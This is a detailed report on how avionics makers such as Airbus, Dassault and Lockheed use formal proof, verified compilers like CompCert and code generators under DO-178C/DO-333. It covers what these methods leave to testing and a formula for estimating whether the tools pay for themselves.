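Airbus published its first research results on program proof in 1999 and began to transfer the tools to its development teams in 2001. Airbus (2004) said in a conference talk that ordinary avionics developers had to be able to use the tools, and that the new process had to bring early benefits and fit easily into existing work.

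The first proof tool was Caveat, also from CEA. Airbus has used it in development since 2002. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes how unit proof replaced unit testing for a critical application on the A380. The switch changed only the design phase and the verification of individual functions. Airbus later used unit proof on the A400M military transport and the A350 airliner.

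Under DO-178B, Airbus had to present unit proof to the authorities as an alternative method of compliance, and coverage was the hardest part of the case. According to Souyris and colleagues, Airbus argued that its set of properties for each function was complete, using proofs and reviews to show this. DO-333 later made similar evidence one of its four activities, so a company starting today doesn't have to invent the argument.

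By 2010 Caveat was becoming obsolete. It also left some work to people, such as reviewing the code for pointers to the same place in memory. Airbus wanted to replace it with Frama-C, but Caveat proved 96% of its proof obligations automatically. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017), a talk by CEA's lead developer on the project, reports that Frama-C proved less than 50% automatically in its first trials in 2011. For one function, Frama-C couldn't even generate the proof obligations in a reasonable time, because the code contained too many checks in a row.

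The difficulty arose partly because automatic provers are sensitive to irrelevant information. A prover that can show that *A* implies *B* may fail when given *A* together with a hundred other facts. CEA's developers wrote a new component that simplifies each obligation before it reaches the prover, then worked through Airbus's benchmark of real modules one problem at a time.

| Year | Obligations proved automatically, weakest module | Strongest module |
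|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 35% | 100% |
| 2014 | 81% | 100% |
| 2016 | 90% | 100% |

Some guidance from engineers brought the weakest module in 2016 up to 95%. Airbus deployed the new tool in 2017, seven years after it began looking for a replacement. Few companies could have arranged this, since a national research organisation had to spend years adapting a tool to one customer's code. Other companies can now benefit from much of the work because CEA included the improvements in public releases of Frama-C.

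### What Airbus has reported

In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues reported that engineers could verify about 90% of the implementation by unit proof, and that about 90% of the proofs were automatic once the engineers had supplied the loop invariants. Tools generated 78% of the design, code and verification data for the example driver. The team was "very confident" that it would achieve a 50% productivity gain in design and unit verification on its first two projects. Airbus had not yet met its original target of cutting the cost of these phases by 75%.

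The 78% refers to the amount of data, not the time it takes to produce. A few lines of DCSL turn into a much longer set of formal annotations, which nobody would have written for an ordinary unit test, so the tools probably save less than 78% of the engineers' time. The 50% was a forecast, although it came from a company with 16 years of experience with unit proof.

More detailed results followed from Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues (2019), in *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering*. About 60 developers had by then used the process over two years, on three new products. Of the 3,315 C functions they had written:

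- 98.5% had passed unit proof, and the team tested the rest
- 10% needed loop invariants
- 2.3% needed an engineer to complete some of the proofs interactively

So for nearly nine functions in ten, the engineers only had to write the contract and the code. The products also contained 230 assembly routines, which unit proof can't handle. If we include these in the total, the team proved about 92% of all functions and routines, close to the 2018 figure.

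The certification authority had accepted the projects' plans, and the projects were on schedule. Airbus had made the process mandatory for all new avionics software it develops in-house. The mandate is probably the best evidence that unit proof is worthwhile, since a company would be unlikely to require it if its own trials had shown that it cost more than testing.

Developers sometimes split the software into too many small functions, and some wrote the code before the contract. Writing the code first undermines the method, because the contract may then describe what the code does instead of what it should do. Some designs needed more rework than expected. Developers complained that, after learning DCSL for the contracts, they had to learn ACSL just to write loop invariants.

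Airbus reported that it got the benefits it expected but gave no figures for cost or productivity. In 2025, *Software is infrastructure* said the company still hadn't published financial estimates. The survey cites typical savings of 30–50% from industry surveys, but these aren't measurements of unit proof at Airbus. The 50% forecast also applies only to design and unit verification, so the saving on a whole project would be smaller.

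### Robustness proofs at Dassault

Since 2004 Dassault Aviation has experimented with proof to show that the flight control software of its Falcon business jets can cope with abnormal inputs. Tools generate this software from a graphical model, and each unit the engineers analyse has about 50,000 lines of C. According to Moy and Ledinot, the model contains a few hundred assertions that must hold even when the inputs are abnormal. About 90% are simple limits on a value. For example, a square root function must never receive a negative number.

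Dassault had found that tests designed to break these assertions were expensive and inconclusive. Its engineers instead argued by hand that no input could violate them, which took about a person-month for each software release.

They now give the inputs a wider range than normal and use Frama-C to calculate how those ranges spread through the program. Abstract interpretation proves about 85% of the assertions and shows that no overflow can occur. Deductive proof deals with the remaining assertions. Setting up the analysis takes an expert in static analysis and an expert on the model about a month, mostly to find extra assertions about the results of complicated numerical functions. After that, the engineers who verify the model can repeat the analysis themselves until someone makes a major change to an algorithm.

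Dassault therefore saves nothing on the first release and about a person-month on each later one, or about nine person-months for a product with ten releases and no major changes. The saving is modest, but the evidence also improves, because the tool examines all the code each time and a tired engineer might not. These savings are relative to manual analysis, so they don't show how much a company would save by replacing tests.

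### What proof leaves to tests and people

Unit proof covers the low-level requirements. At Airbus, the high-level requirements are informal, so engineers must still test whether the program meets them. Souyris and colleagues wrote in 2009 that no cost-effective industrial technique could prove that a complete avionics program in C met its requirements. Airbus still relied on integration tests to check this in its newer process.

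Some tests also still have to run on the real hardware. For a new aircraft, manufacturers often develop the computer and its software at the same time, and software tests help them find faults in the computer. A company that drops most of its tests may discover those faults later.

Unit proof can also miss mistakes between functions. To keep proofs small, Frama-C uses only the interface of any function that the code calls. For example, another function in the driver might call the transfer function and treat every result except BUSY as success. If the caller's contract contains the same misunderstanding, both functions pass their proofs, and the software uses data from a failed transfer. In 2009 Airbus was researching "integration proof", which would analyse groups of functions together, but had not yet worked out how to demonstrate coverage for it.

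A contract can also be wrong, and a proof will then confirm that the code contains the same mistake. Airbus's example may have a gap of this kind. According to the register's description, the busy bit is off when the transfer has finished, hit an error or been aborted. The contract requires OK whenever the busy and error bits are both off, so the function would apparently report an aborted transfer as complete. Another part of the driver may handle aborted transfers. If not, neither the proof nor unit tests based on the same contract would reveal the problem.

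DO-333 therefore requires people to review whether each formal requirement faithfully represents the informal one behind it. Some of the time that the team saves on tests is worth spending on this review. Brown and colleagues point out that requirements now cause most software errors. Writing requirements formally can help, because it forces engineers to answer questions they would otherwise put off until they write the code.

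Formal proof does not work for all code. Besides assembly routines, Airbus has had difficulty proving functions that use data structures such as linked lists, in which each item contains the memory address of the next. The team can test these functions without rewriting their requirements, because the DCSL compiler can also turn a contract into a test program. The tester chooses the input values, and the program checks the results against the contract. A configuration file records which method applies to each function, so none goes unverified.

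Finding people with the right skills can be harder than finding suitable code. Airbus gives every developer 12 days of training and has specialists to help them, and it notes that engineering schools now teach formal methods. Dassault needs an expert whenever a major change affects its analysis. Smaller companies may not have such experts.

*An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C* (Dordowsky, 2015) describes a trial at ESG, a medium-sized company in Munich. Its engineers used ACSL to write the requirements for one function from a real DO-178C project, but they only partially verified the code. Dordowsky doubted whether a company with limited resources could make deductive proof part of its normal process. Frama-C has improved considerably since then, as Airbus's results show, but ESG's experience is probably closer than Airbus's to what most newcomers should expect.

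Such a company doesn't have to convert a whole project at once. DO-333 allows an applicant to use proof for only a few objectives, and Airbus mixes proof and tests even within a single module. A newcomer could start with short functions with complicated logic but few loops or pointers, where tests are most likely to miss a combination and an automatic prover is most likely to succeed.

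## Making sure the compiled program still has the proved properties

Unit proof shows that C source code meets its low-level requirements, but the aircraft runs the executable object code compiled from it, and DO-178C's testing objectives concern that object code. Unit tests run on the target computer also check the compiler's work, because a compiler error can make a test fail. A team that replaces those tests with proof loses this check.

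The driver function from the previous section reports whether a data transfer is busy, has failed or is complete. If a compiler defect made the machine code check the wrong bit for errors, the proof would still succeed because the C code is correct. But a unit test that set the error bit and expected ERROR would fail.

DO-333 requires the applicant to show that the proved properties still hold after compilation. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* calls this "an open topic" with several possible approaches. A team that drops unit tests of generated code has the same problem, because KCG's qualification covers only the step from model to C.

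### Keeping the compiler predictable

The simplest precaution is to restrict what the compiler has to do. Teams ban language features that compile in complicated ways, choose the compiler's options carefully and study its list of known defects. At level A they have often switched off optimisation as well, which makes the program slower.

In *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software*, Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues explain why Airbus did this. Its flight control software consists mostly of many copies of a limited set of operations, such as sums, filters and delays, which a qualified generator arranges in sequence. Airbus can't qualify its compiler because it buys the compiler and doesn't know how it works internally. Few companies could, since only the vendor has the design and development records that TQL-1 requires. A long history of successful use is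 not enough for such a critical tool. Checking all the machine code after every compilation would also be too slow, because Airbus expects to code and verify a million-line program in a few days.

Without optimisation, the compiler turns each operation into one of a few fixed patterns of instructions. Engineers test each pattern once, with MC/DC, and then automatically check that every operation in the compiled program matches a tested pattern.

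Optimisation would break this method. Here is how a compiler might translate *y* = (*a* + *b*) + *c*, with *t* as the intermediate result:

```
Without optimisation      With optimisation

load a                    load a
load b                    load b
add                       add
store t
load t
load c                    load c
add                       add
store y                   store y
```

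The optimised code keeps *t* inside the processor instead of writing it to memory and reading it back. The two sums no longer have the same pattern, and each pattern might change with the operations around it, so engineers have no short list of patterns to test.

### Tracing machine code back to the source

Level A projects have to compare source code with object code even if they test everything. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, by Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, gives two reasons, depending on where the team measures structural coverage. If the team measures it on the source code, the tests might execute every line without executing some instructions that the compiler added. If the team measures it on the object code, it must show that the result is equivalent to MC/DC, because machine code may not contain the compound decisions in the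 source.

AdaCore gives examples of code that an Ada compiler may add. It may add a check to each assignment if a variable may only hold values from 1 to 10, or a loop if a program copies part of an array. AdaCore's printed version of the range check accepts a value that is at least 1 *or* at most 10, which is true of every number. This is only a slip in the guide, but if a compiler inserted such a check, the check would never stop a wrong value, and a reviewer reading the source code wouldn't see the problem.

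A compiler vendor can do much of this work once for many customers. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* covers one version of its GNAT Pro compiler. For such studies, AdaCore compiles samples of the language features that common coding standards allow, finds the object code that doesn't correspond to the source, and writes requirements and tests for it. The results depend on the compiler version, options and coding standard, so a customer who changes any of these may need a new analysis.

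A traceability study isn't enough when proof has replaced the tests, because it concentrates on code the compiler added and relies on tests to cover the rest. The faulty driver function would probably pass such a study, since every instruction corresponds to something in the source, even though one checks the wrong bit. AdaCore therefore points out that the team must also verify the behaviour of the traceable code.

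### Testing a sample

Camus and Dion proposed a sample test for KCG's code that covers every construct the generator uses. The test is fairly cheap because the team can reuse the results until it changes the compiler or its options. Hand-written code is more varied, so it needs a larger sample or a stricter coding standard.

The method assumes that the compiler translates a construct correctly everywhere if it does so in the sample. That is reasonable without optimisation, but the two sums above show why it is risky with optimisation. Airbus's pattern check provides better evidence, because it examines every operation in the real program.

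AdaCore suggests another option for SPARK, a subset of Ada in which a function's contract can also run as code. The team runs its higher-level tests once with the contract checks switched on. If no check fails, AdaCore considers this sufficient evidence that the compiler preserved the proved properties. The extra cost is low because the team needs these tests anyway. However, the tests cover only some of the possible inputs to each function, and if the team then removes the checks, the program that flies will differ from the one it tested. An applicant should get the authority's agreement before relying on this method alone.

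### Checking each compilation

After each run of the compiler, translation validation uses a separate program to try to prove that the output is equivalent to the source. This program is the checker that would be qualified.

For the two sums, a validator could work through both versions of the machine code using symbols instead of numbers. The final value of *y* is (*a* + *b*) + *c* in both, so the versions agree. If the compiler changed the calculation to *a* + (*b* + *c*), the validator should reject it for floating-point numbers, because the two orders of addition can round differently.

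A validator can raise false alarms when it fails to recognise a correct optimisation. Souyris and colleagues reported in 2009 that Airbus had considered this approach alongside a proved compiler. In 2012, Bedin França and colleagues judged that a general validator would be harder to qualify and turn into an industrial tool.

Developers can also combine the two approaches by leaving a complicated optimisation unproved and proving the validator that checks its results. CompCert, the compiler Airbus chose, has used this method since version 2.0 in 2013 for register allocation, the step that decides which values stay inside the processor.

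### CompCert's theorem

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers have proved that it translates programs correctly. They wrote and proved most of it with the proof assistant Coq. It came out of research at Inria, the French computer science institute, and the German company AbsInt has marketed it under a licensing agreement since 2014. According to the CompCert manual, the first proof that a compiler is correct appeared in 1967, for a compiler of arithmetic expressions.

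The theorem concerns a program's observable behaviour. This means whether the program finishes, runs forever or goes wrong, together with the sequence of its input and output operations and their values. Write *B*(*S*) for the set of possible behaviours of the source program *S*, and *B*(*M*) for those of the assembly program *M* that CompCert produces. If *S* never goes wrong, then:

*B*(*M*) ⊆ *B*(*S*)

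The compiled program can do only what the source program could do. If engineers have proved that every behaviour in *B*(*S*) meets a requirement, every behaviour in *B*(*M*) meets it too. CompCert compiles in several passes, and its developers proved this relationship for each pass, so it also holds for the whole sequence.

Reading a hardware register counts as an input operation if the programmer has marked it "volatile", meaning its value can change at any time. The driver function's contract requires it to read the status register exactly once. If the source code does so, the theorem rules out a second read in the compiled code.

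The basic theorem doesn't guarantee that the intermediate results of a calculation survive compilation, because they aren't normally observable. Airbus needed this guarantee because it verifies individual operations, so CompCert's developers added annotations. The theorem treats each annotation as a point where the program prints chosen variables, although annotations produce no machine instructions. By placing them at the start and end of each operation, Airbus can show that the compiled program performs the operations in the same order as in the source code, with the same inputs and results.

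The theorem has several limits:

- It gives no guarantee about what happens after the source program goes wrong, for example by reading past the end of an array. The team must rule out such errors separately, as Airbus does with Astrée.
- It allows the compiler to refuse a program, as Blazy (2014), in *Compiling avionics software with a formally verified compiler*, notes. This is inconvenient but safe, because the team gets no program to fly.
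- It doesn't cover all of the front end, the part that reads the C code. A CompCert release in 2023 fixed minor issues in the unverified part.
- It stops at assembly language, so other tools still have to turn this into an executable file. According to AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert*, a separate tool called Valex compares the linked file with the assembly code.
- It doesn't cover running time, stack use or faults in the processor.

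### What Airbus gained in speed

In 2011 Bedin França and colleagues compiled about 2,500 files from a prototype close to real flight control software. They compared CompCert with Airbus's usual compiler, using that compiler's unoptimised code as the baseline:

| Compiler and settings | Code size | Reads from cache memory | Worst-case execution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual compiler, optimised except for register allocation | +0.8% | +19.9% | −0.5% |
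| CompCert | −25.7% | −76.4% | −12.0% |
| Usual compiler, fully optimised | −38.2% | −81.8% | −18.4% |

CompCert achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that full optimisation would have brought. Nearly all the benefit depended on better register allocation, which removes unnecessary loads and stores like those of *t* above.

A larger trial in 2012 used about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight control program. Bedin França and colleagues found that worst-case execution time fell by an average of 10.6% per task. The slowest modules improved by only 3.8%, largely because they spend much of their time waiting for hardware.

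*Software is infrastructure* repeats the 12% figure as an improvement to some of Airbus's software, but 10.6% is the better figure for planning because it comes from a more complete program. Both apply only to a company that currently compiles without optimisation. They measure savings in processor time, not in the cost of certification. A manufacturer can use the saved time to add functions without buying a faster computer.

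### From experiment to certification credit

By 2018 Airbus was transferring CompCert to operational projects. Brahmi and colleagues expected the compiler to make the usual level A traceability analysis unnecessary. They named the Multi-Function Computer of ATR's regional aircraft as one of the next projects for Airbus's new process.

CompCert was qualified at the beginning of 2026 for the new generation of the Multi-Function Computer on the ATR 42 and 72. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) reports that this was the first time an applicant could claim certification credit under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330 for using a compiler on critical avionics software. The credit supports DO-333's property preservation objective, even with optimisation switched on. Proofs about the source code can then replace certain tests of whether the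 compiled program meets its low-level requirements and is robust.

This is the best available evidence that an authority will accept a proved compiler, but it doesn't show that the approach is cheap. The qualification came about 15 years after the first Airbus study, and CompCert's developers call it "a huge effort" by AbsInt with guidance from Airbus. AbsInt gives no figure for the savings. Later applicants can use its qualification kit, but they still have to qualify the compiler for their own projects. CompCert also can't be used for Ada code or for processors it doesn't support.

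### Analysing the compiled program directly

Tools that calculate worst-case execution time and stack use largely avoid the problem, because they analyse the compiled program itself. Airbus uses two AbsInt tools, aiT for execution time and StackAnalyzer for stack use. Souyris and colleagues report that both had been qualified as verification tools by 2009.

Airbus used to calculate a program's maximum running time by adding up the maximum times for short pieces of code. That stopped working when processors gained caches and pipelines, because the time an instruction takes now depends on what ran before it. aiT uses a detailed model of the processor to calculate an upper limit on the program's running time. The limit is only as reliable as the model, and it is usually somewhat too high, so the team has to leave some processor time unused.

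These tools sometimes need information from the source code. Suppose a program converts a measurement into a position in a table of ten entries. aiT may be unable to determine the possible positions and have to allow for a read from any address in memory, which can make the estimate uselessly high. An engineer can specify that the position is always between 0 and 9, but aiT also needs the processor register that holds that number. In unoptimised code, the fixed pattern makes the register easy to find. With CompCert, an annotation carries the information into the assembly code, and the theorem guarantees that the annotation refers to the right value.

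StackAnalyzer needs similar information when a program calculates which function to call next. At Airbus, Astrée works out the possible functions from the source code and passes the list to StackAnalyzer. The stack limit then depends partly on the compiler preserving what Astrée found.

### The tests that remain

Whichever method the team uses, it still needs several types of test:

- Hardware and software integration tests show that the program works with the real computer, including its memory, devices and interrupts. An emulator can run many other tests, but AdaCore explains that these need the target computer because some errors appear only there.
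- Timing tests show that the program responds on time when it exchanges data with real equipment. aiT's limit covers the program's own running time, but a device may respond later than its specification promises.
- Tests against the high-level requirements, which Airbus still writes informally, show that the functions work together to do what the software is for.

Tests that run the final program on the target also exercise the compiler, assembler and linker, so they may catch a translation error that the other methods missed.

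## Working out whether the tools pay

Every tool leaves part of a project untouched, such as hand-written drivers or integration tests. When a vendor promises a 50% saving, this usually means 50% of the work the tool reaches, so a company has to convert the figure before comparing it with the price:

*net saving per project* = *C* × *r* × *s* − *v* − *F* / *n*

- *C* is what the project would cost without the tool.
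- *r* is the share of that cost that the tool reaches.
- *s* is the saving within that share.
- *v* is what the company pays again on every project, such as licences and its own part of the qualification work.
- *F* is the one-off cost of training people, converting old designs and setting up the process.
- *n* is the number of projects that share the one-off cost.

### A generator on 10,000 lines of code

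Take Camus and Dion's average of 16 person-years for 10,000 lines of level B software, and suppose a generator writes 70% of the code, as on the Airbus A340-500 computer. Their estimates of the saving on generated code then give these results, before subtracting the cost of the tool:

| Generator | Saving on the generated part | Saving on the whole project | Person-years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
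| Unqualified | 15–20% | 10.5–14% | 1.7–2.2 |
| Qualified | 50% | 35% | 5.6 |

Qualification is therefore worth about 3.4 to 3.9 person-years for every 10,000 lines. That is the most a company should spend on a qualified generator beyond the price of an unqualified one, including its own engineers' time on qualification.

The calculation assumes that cost is proportional to lines of code, so that 70% of the code accounts for 70% of the work. Hand-written code may well cost more per line, because it tends to include hardware drivers and other awkward parts. If it costs twice as much per line, the generated code accounts for only 54% of the work, and the saving falls from 5.6 person-years to 4.3.

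Lines are also hard to count consistently. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, describes SHOLIS, a system that warns a ship's crew when conditions are unsafe for helicopters. SHOLIS took 19 person-years and has 133,000 lines, or 7,000 per person-year, 11 times Camus and Dion's average. But most of those lines are comments, blanks and annotations for the analysis tools. Counting only the 14,000 executable statements gives 737 per person-year, 18% above the average. A company should therefore take *r* from its engineers' timesheets on a previous project, not from a line count.

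The value of qualification is especially sensitive to *s*. Part of the 50% comes from dropping structural coverage of the generated code, which an authority may not allow. If the true figure is 35%, the qualified generator saves 3.9 person-years instead of 5.6, and its advantage over an unqualified one drops by about half, to between 1.7 and 2.2 person-years.

### How many projects it takes

The tool breaks even when the savings, after each project's own costs, have repaid the one-off cost:

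*n* = *F* / (*C* × *r* × *s* − *v*)

Suppose training and set-up take 6 person-years, and licences and qualification add the equivalent of another 2 on each project. Both figures are placeholders that a company should replace with quotations and its own estimates.

| Size of each project | Share reached | Saving within it | Saved per project, after its own costs | Breaks even on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
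| 10,000 lines | 70% | 50% | 3.6 person-years | 2nd project |
| 10,000 lines | 70% | 30% | 1.4 person-years | 5th project |
| 10,000 lines | 40% | 50% | 1.2 person-years | 5th project |
| 10,000 lines | 40% | 30% | −0.1 person-years | Never |
| 50,000 lines | 40% | 30% | 7.6 person-years | 1st project |

The projects in the last two rows use the same tool with the same modest results and differ only in size. Size matters so much because a qualification kit costs roughly the same however much code the tool handles.

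A company with a single product can still recover its costs through updates. In the first row, it is 2.4 person-years short after the initial version. Suppose each update would conventionally cost a fifth as much as the original software. If the company keeps the same version of the tool and has no further qualification costs, it saves 1.1 person-years per update and breaks even on the third. With the less optimistic saving in the second row, it needs seven updates.

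The threshold is much higher for a company that wants to qualify its own generator. AdaCore's engineers estimated that conventional verification of such a tool might cost $5 million, which is 25 person-years, again assuming $200,000 per person-year. At a saving of 3.4 to 3.9 person-years per 10,000 lines, the company would have to use the generator on projects totalling roughly 64,000 to 74,000 lines just to recover the cost of verifying it, without counting the cost of writing it.

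The formula leaves out the value of time, which can make the tools look better or worse than they are. A person-year saved on an update ten years from now is worth less than one spent today on training. But Camus and Dion report that the average avionics project runs 35% behind schedule and 46% over budget, and argue that reaching the market first gives a company a competitive advantage. For a manufacturer whose aircraft is waiting for software, a few months saved could be worth more than all the labour in the table.

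### Errors caught before testing

The most striking published savings come from the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport whose new avionics also needed civil certification to DO-178B. Lockheed wrote the mission computer's software in SPARK, the analysable subset of Ada, and ran its analysis tool on the code before compiling or testing it. Amey (2002), in *Correctness By Construction*, quotes Lockheed as saying that the FAA's most rigorous levels of testing found very few errors and cost less than a fifth of the industry norm. Amey worked for Praxis Critical Systems, which sold SPARK.

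One of his examples shows where the money went before. A function decided whether an alarm bell should ring in the cockpit. In simplified form, it worked like this:

```
if event = warning       then result := true
else if event = advisory then result := false
return result
```

The programmer forgot the third type of event, a caution, for which the bell should also ring. For a caution, the function returned whatever happened to be in memory. Most random values count as "true", so the function usually gave the right answer, and a test that executed that path would normally pass. Engineers spent a week looking for the cause of the occasional failures. After they converted the module to SPARK, the analysis found the undefined value in 20 minutes.

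An error like this costs more than the week of searching, because the team has to repeat tests after correcting it, sometimes for all the software in the same configuration item. At level A, these include the MC/DC tests. Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK*, a brochure that includes a paper written jointly with Lockheed, describes this repetition as a major part of project costs. Programmers wrote SPARK at about the same speed as ordinary Ada, so the saving came from testing once instead of several times.

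The SHOLIS project compared proof with testing in more detail, although it followed British defence standards instead of DO-178B. The developers wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and the code in SPARK. They recorded the faults each activity found and the days it took. Proofs about the specification found the most faults per person-day. Proofs about the code also found more per person-day than unit testing, even though much of the unit testing came first and had already removed the easier faults. All the proof work took 7% of the total effort, or about 1.3 person-years.

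That makes proof look like good value, but the team did the unit tests as well, so they didn't measure what leaving them out would have saved. The unit and integration tests also found faults in two small but critical calculations where SPARK's proofs couldn't deal with rounding errors. King and colleagues, most of whom worked for Praxis, point out that this was a commercial project, not a scientific experiment, and that they hadn't analysed how serious the faults were.

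Rockwell Collins, which makes avionics, came closer to an experiment in a project for the US Air Force. Two teams examined the part of an unmanned aircraft's flight control software that handles failures of redundant components, one with a model checker and the other with tests. They worked from the same requirements and communicated only through one engineer at Lockheed Martin. The model-checking team found 12 errors and the testing team found none. Cofer, Whalen and Miller, who worked at Rockwell Collins, report that model checking also took a third less time.

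The result is less one-sided than it sounds. Miller writes in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that the testing found nothing mainly because it was not a comprehensive test programme. Of the 12 errors, three concerned requirements that the developers hadn't implemented yet, one was redundant and two led to changes in the requirements. Lockheed Martin classed the other six as too minor to affect flight safety. Rockwell Collins also had to extend its translation software to read Lockheed's models, and neither account makes clear whether the comparison includes that time. The trial is good evidence that model checking finds some errors cheaply. It doesn't show how much a company would save on certification, because the model checker did not replace any tests that the authorities required.

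### Why the second project costs less

Rockwell Collins also measured how much practice reduces the time a proof takes. In 1993 and 1994 it worked with the research institute SRI to prove that the AAMP5 processor's microcode carried out its instructions correctly. When the team repeated the exercise on a second design, the AAMP-FV, the time fell from 308 hours per instruction to about 38.

Much of this drop comes from spreading the hours not spent on proofs over more instructions. On the AAMP5, specification, management and training took 2,590 hours and the proofs took 800, but the team completed proofs for only 11 instructions. On the AAMP-FV it completed 57. If the team had spread the 2,590 hours over 57 instructions, with the same proof effort for each, the AAMP5 would have taken about 118 hours per instruction. The figure fell further, from 118 to 38, because the team reused its libraries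 and proof strategies, the processor's own designers could now write the specifications, and the AAMP-FV was a simpler processor designed to be easy to verify.

Microcode isn't typical avionics software, but the same lesson applies to the formula. A trial project includes nearly all of *F*, and *n* is only 1, so the tool looks far more expensive than it will be later. Miller concludes that a company's first experiments are a poor guide to what formal verification will cost it.

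Lockheed reported a similar effect on its next aircraft, the smaller C-27J, where productivity was four times as high as on the C-130J. The process was mature by then, and Lockheed also reused some of the code, so only part of the gain came from experience with SPARK.

A method can also stop saving effort if the software changes too much. At Dassault, setting up the robustness proofs takes about a person-month, and the proofs save about the same amount on each release. If every third release contains a major algorithm change that requires the experts to repeat the full set-up, the company saves about two person-months every three releases, but it saves nothing if every release contains such a change.

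### How far to trust the percentages

Lockheed's claims for the C-130J are hard to reconcile. It reported four times the productivity of its earlier comparable programmes, which means a 75% cut in costs. It also said that development cost half as much as typical non-safety-critical software. Amey repeats a common estimate that level A software costs five times as much as non-critical software, and on that basis Lockheed would have saved 90%.

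The two results have different baselines, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a company can't use either to set a budget. SPARK also can't have produced the whole gain, because even if testing had been half the cost of a normal project, cutting it by four-fifths would save only 40%. The rest presumably came from other parts of Lockheed's process, which included precise tables of requirements and templates for repetitive code. The software was also unusually suitable, because its 200,000 lines performed many independent functions that were simple to describe.

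Comparisons of quality on the C-130J are also disputed. Amey reports that a later study for the UK Ministry of Defence examined software that had already passed level A certification and found a tenth as many remaining errors in the SPARK code as in ordinary Ada. Daniels, in the mailing-list discussion *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), disagrees with conclusions that others had drawn from the aircraft's analysis data. He helped to analyse the code at Lloyd's Register, and says time pressure forced his team to analyse it before anyone had tested it. Another message in the same discussion adds that the analysts counted everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. The two accounts may describe different rounds of analysis, but the data are a weak basis for estimating how much rework SPARK prevents.

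More recently, *Software is infrastructure* says that industry surveys indicate typical savings of 30–50% from formal verification, but neither of the two publications it cites is an industry survey. The first, an article by Moy and Ledinot, describes the experience of Airbus and Dassault. It says that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it makes maintenance easier, and gives Dassault's person-month per release, but it contains no such percentage. The second is a 2012 conference talk, whose published abstract names cost reduction as the strongest motive for using model checking but gives no figure. The range may be right for some projects, but nobody should use it as a measured result.

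*Software is infrastructure* also includes results from other industries. Philips Healthcare reported three times the productivity when it generated code for X-ray machines from formally checked tables, but it measured productivity in lines of code, and generated code can take more lines to do the same job. A European railway project calculated that formal methods would bring benefits worth 5.05 times their cost, but this was a projection.

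Airbus's early projection was much lower. Camus and Dion cite Pilarski's 1998 paper for an estimate that proof might save 10% on top of the savings from code generation, and add that this still needed to be confirmed on a large scale. Airbus has not published what proof has saved since then, so the only later figure is its 2018 forecast of a 50% productivity gain in design and unit verification.

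The formula can show whether the two estimates are compatible. Suppose a generator writes 70% of the software and engineers use unit proof on the other 30%. If design and unit verification make up half the cost of that 30%, and proof halves their cost, the saving is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5% of the project's original cost, which is close to the old projection of 10%. If people write all the code by hand, the same assumptions give 25%. The old projection is therefore plausible for flight control software, most of which comes from generators, but probably too low for drivers and operating systems.

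Some advocates don't promise a saving. Hall (2007), in *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, says that Praxis's approach, which included SPARK, costs no more than conventional development and produces far fewer defects. Lucas Aerospace, in an earlier trial described on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, planned to compare a project using formal methods with a baseline project. It expected to reduce the cost of verification and corrections by at least 10%. If verification is 70% of the budget, a 10% reduction would save about 7% of the total.

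Nearly all the favourable results for proof and analysis, like those for code generators, come from vendors or satisfied customers, and none compares the full cost of similar certified projects with and without the tools. Disappointing results seldom appear in print, though Chapman, also of Praxis, describes a less successful SPARK project alongside three successes. Until a company has its own data, it would be sensible to assume half the percentage saving the vendor claims and check whether the tool is still worth buying.

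### Why many companies still test by hand

Most of the industry hasn't switched, partly because the costs come before any savings and often fall on a different budget. Moy and Ledinot attribute the savings at Airbus and Dassault largely to repeated work during maintenance. A manager whose responsibility ends when the aircraft is certified pays for the training and set-up but may never benefit from the cheaper updates.

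An established process is also expensive to replace, and Miller writes that researchers greatly underestimate this. Once a company has trained hundreds of engineers in one set of tools, and the certification authorities have accepted the whole process, the company changes that process only for very compelling reasons. Miller therefore recommends adapting the analysis to the modelling tools that engineers already use. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota wrote software that translates Simulink and SCADE models into the languages of several model checkers. By the end of one project, the engineers who designed an airliner's display software were checking its properties after every change.

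Legacy code often has no model to translate and no contract to prove. Hall argues that it is much easier to show that a well-constructed program is correct than to analyse a poorly constructed one. A manufacturer with a million lines of certified code would have to write the missing requirements formally, probably restructure some of the code, and then reverify whatever it changed. This work is unlikely to pay for itself if the software already works and rarely changes.

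The tools can also analyze less of some programs than others. Model checkers work best on logic with yes-or-no values and short lists of options, and Miller found that every system Rockwell Collins examined had large parts like this. They worked much less well on a component that calculated commands for six control surfaces using floating-point numbers. The engineers had to convert these numbers to integers, which lost precision and made the analysis unsound. The analysis still found five errors, but a company couldn't use an unsound analysis to replace tests under DO-333.

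Skills are a bigger obstacle for some methods than for others. Miller says engineers could use the simpler model checkers after a couple of days' training, with continuing support. The SHOLIS proofs needed four engineers, all with several years' experience of formal methods. Hall, an enthusiast, complains that proof is inaccessible to "all but a small priesthood" and that the people who know the application often can't read a formal specification. That can be costly, because they are the most likely to notice a wrong requirement.

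Certification authorities are another source of uncertainty, because the first applicant to use a method has to prepare new arguments without knowing how long approval will take. CompCert's qualification came about 15 years after Airbus's first study. Later applicants benefit from the precedent, so each company has a reason to let another go first.

Small companies have the most difficulty because they have few projects to spread the one-off costs over. A supplier that certifies one 10,000-line product every few years could need a decade or more to reach the fifth project in the table. By then it would probably have had to replace the tool or requalify a newer version. It may do better to hire specialists for one difficult component, or to use a model checker only for finding errors. In the second case, it would still have to run all the required tests, but it would avoid the cost of qualifying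 the tool and should have to repeat fewer tests.

Larger companies can reasonably make the same choice. On SHOLIS, the most productive proofs were of the specification, before any code existed. A company that writes precise requirements and checks them early may already have much of the benefit, so full code proof would add less.
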